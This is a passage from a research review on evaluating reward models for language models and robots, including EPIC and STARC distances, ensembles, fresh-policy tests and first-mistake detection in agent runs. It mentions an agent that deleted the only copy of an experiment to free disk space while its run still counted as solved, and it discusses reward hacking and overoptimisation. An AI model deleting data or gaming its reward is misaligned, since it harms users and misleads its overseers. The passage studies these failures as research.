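| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Right choices with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Right choices with wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
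|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In one example from Lai and colleagues, a reward model correctly prefers a comforting reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses a bulleted list. They also trained the same policy with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, and the reward rose steadily both times. On separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

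Two reward models are too few to establish a general rule. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also judged whether the models' reasons matched them. A model's stated reason also may not be what determined its choice. Still, reading the reasons takes little effort and could reveal a preference for a phrase or a format before training starts.

A reward model also needs to distinguish between the answers it scores during training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that did well on a fixed test but gave nearly identical rewards within each group of answers, which left GRPO little to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied rewards and produced the best policy, although the researchers examined only eight groups per judge.

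### Distances between reward functions

In a simulation where researchers know the true reward, they can compare it with a learned one without training a policy. Simply subtracting one from the other would exaggerate the difference, because doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called **EPIC** that ignores three kinds of change:

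- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding the same constant to every reward
- adding potential-based shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state

The first step removes any shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states. Whatever shaping adds to the first term, the average takes away again. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards:

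distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In the paper's experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments.

Adding a constant is harmless only if the agent can't change how long the task lasts. If researchers calculated EPIC over the delivery van's moves alone, it would ignore the extra 2 points per move that made the van avoid its destination. EPIC also scores random combinations of states and actions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that these combinations can fall outside the learned reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate.

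*STARC* (2023) proves that a small distance of this kind does not guarantee that two rewards rank policies similarly. Suppose two rewards both add 100 or −100 at every step, depending on a coin toss that the agent can't influence. One also gives 1 for repairing a bug and −1 for hiding it, and the other does the reverse. If both actions are equally common, the rewards have a correlation of 0.9998 and an EPIC distance of 0.01 because they share the coin toss, even though they favour opposite actions every time.

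**STARC** distances avoid this by averaging each action's reward over the states that could follow it, which removes the effect of the coin toss. They also remove shaping and put both rewards on the same scale. The distance between the two rewards is then the largest possible. The averaging requires knowing how the environment responds to each action, and both distances need a trusted reward for comparison. Nobody can write down such a reward for a helpful answer, so these distances are mainly useful for testing reward-learning methods in simulations.

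### When several reward models agree

Without the true reward, developers can train several reward models, known as an **ensemble**, and look for disagreement. If the scores differ widely, at least one is wrong. Developers can then ask people to judge the case, or train on a more cautious score:

cautious score = average score − k × standard deviation of the scores

A larger k penalises disagreement more. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a score is right, because models can share an error. If every model adds 2 points for "I have double-checked this", their average also rises by 2 points and the standard deviation stays the same.

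Models trained on the same data are especially likely to agree. *PoEM* (2026) predicted the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model from those of other models. Five smaller models from the same family, trained on the same human preferences, accounted for 87% of the variation in its scores for answers to the same prompt. Nine models from other groups accounted for 55%. Some of that shared variation must reflect real quality, but developers learn more from agreement between models with different training data.

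### Training a fresh policy

A more direct test is to stop updating the reward model, train a new policy on it from scratch and measure the real outcome. The policy needs to be new because a reward model is often trained alongside a policy, and people correct the reward model's mistakes only on the behaviour that policy shows. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed that evaluating only the original policy can miss reward models that fail when used to train a new one.

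*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied this test to corrected rewards in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose management and a pandemic. New policies performed almost as well as possible in all three. But performance on the glucose task got worse when training ran much longer than it had while the reward was being corrected. The test should therefore run for at least as long as the planned training.

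The outcome also needs a measure separate from the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from a reference judge, on a different scale, fell from 803 to 502. This pattern is typical of overoptimisation, but the paper does not treat the fall as proof that people would have liked the answers less.

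In the coding example, a fresh policy would soon write the phrase in almost every clip, and counting the bugs it fixed would show whether its work had improved. The drawback is that each version of the reward model needs its own training run. The test also takes a year if the real outcome takes a year.

### Finding the first mistake

A correct final result does not show whether a reward model scored the individual steps correctly. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 agent runs on software repair, computer terminal tasks and biological data analysis. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, meaning the first step that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that led away from any solution. The researchers then tested six language models as judges on 1,423 of the runs.

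The table shows the best result for each kind of task. F1 combines the share of flagged runs that failed with the share of failures the judge caught. The last column shows what a judge would score by calling every run a failure.

| Task | Exact first mistake found | F1 for recognising failed runs | F1 if every run is called a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 26.8% | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| Terminal tasks | 32.3% | 88.2 | 85.7 |
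| Biological data analysis | 63.2% | 80.0 | 54.3 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising a failed run is much easier than locating its first mistake. The last column weakens that conclusion for the two longer kinds of task, where the best judges barely beat one that ignores the run. On software repair, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failures, but 39% of the runs it flagged as failures were actually correct. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68% of failures.

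Final results can also hide harm. One agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space, and its run still counted as solved. About 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

The researchers also trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on the step labels. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. Scout picked the attempt it rated most likely to be correct as a whole, so these gains don't show that locating or correcting mistakes helped. The larger gain also amounts to only seven or eight of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks.

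*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested correction more directly. Its system looks for the earliest error that caused a failure, and an agent then retries the task with that diagnosis in its instructions. Average success over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. But simply asking a language model to find the error raised it to 87.3%, so the more elaborate diagnosis added only 1.6 points. The comparison did not include a second attempt without feedback, which would also have solved some tasks.

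That test assumed the system knew which runs had failed. In a more realistic test, the agent received lessons from failures on a third of the tasks before attempting the rest, and its success rate rose by 5.7 points on average. The diagnoses helped even though the system found the exact step where the run went wrong in only 24% of failed SWE-Bench Pro runs, which averaged about 120 steps.

### Reward models for robots

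Robots make some of these checks easier, because people can see whether a shirt is folded. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, trained a reward model to estimate a robot's progress from video. Earlier methods often labelled progress by elapsed time, so a fully flattened shirt could count as anywhere from 20% to 80% of the way through the task, depending on how long the flattening took. SARM first identifies the stage and then estimates progress within it:

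progress = average share of time for earlier stages + average share for this stage × fraction of this stage completed

If flattening takes 40% of the time on average, a newly flattened shirt always counts as 40%. The researchers also trained SARM on clips that partly run backwards, to prepare it for setbacks. They tested it on human demonstrations and on 36 real attempts by robots, which it had to classify as successes, partial successes or failures:

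| Reward model | Mean squared error on demonstrations | Robot attempts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND (an earlier method) | 0.019 | 27 of 36 |
| SARM without reversed clips | 0.008 | 30 of 36 |
| SARM | 0.009 | 35 of 36 |

The version with the lowest error on demonstrations was worse at judging real attempts, so a developer who tested only on demonstrations would have chosen the wrong one. The researchers then used SARM to give more weight to demonstrations that made progress. A robot trained this way folded a flattened shirt 83% of the time and a crumpled one 67% of the time, compared with 8% and 0% for ordinary imitation. These figures measure actual folding success, but the robot was still imitating people rather than searching for the highest score, so it had little chance to exploit errors in the reward.

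*The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) also tests robot reward models on unfamiliar behaviour, because training a policy with every version of the reward model would be impractical. Its benchmark has 250 attempts by two robot policies, neither of which supplied training data. Human judges scored the attempts and could give partial credit. The researchers used the same benchmark to decide how much data to train on, so it is not a fully independent test of the reward models they chose.

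*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses general-purpose models instead of training a new one. A language model divides a task into subgoals, and a vision-language model estimates progress from the robot's camera images. The robot earns a reward whenever the estimate reaches a new high. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the robot earns 0.8 for the false peak, then nothing for real progress until the estimate passes 0.9. The researchers remove such peaks by comparing each estimate with its neighbours.

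On CHORES, a set of simulated household tasks, the method raised success by up to 56 percentage points over the original policy. It beat the best existing reinforcement learning methods by up to 5 points on familiar tasks and 10 on unfamiliar ones. The vision-language model helped set up the critic only during the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps. After that, the reward came from completing the task and from the policy's confidence in its own actions, with more weight on completion. The results therefore don't show whether the progress estimates would remain reliable if a policy trained on them throughout.
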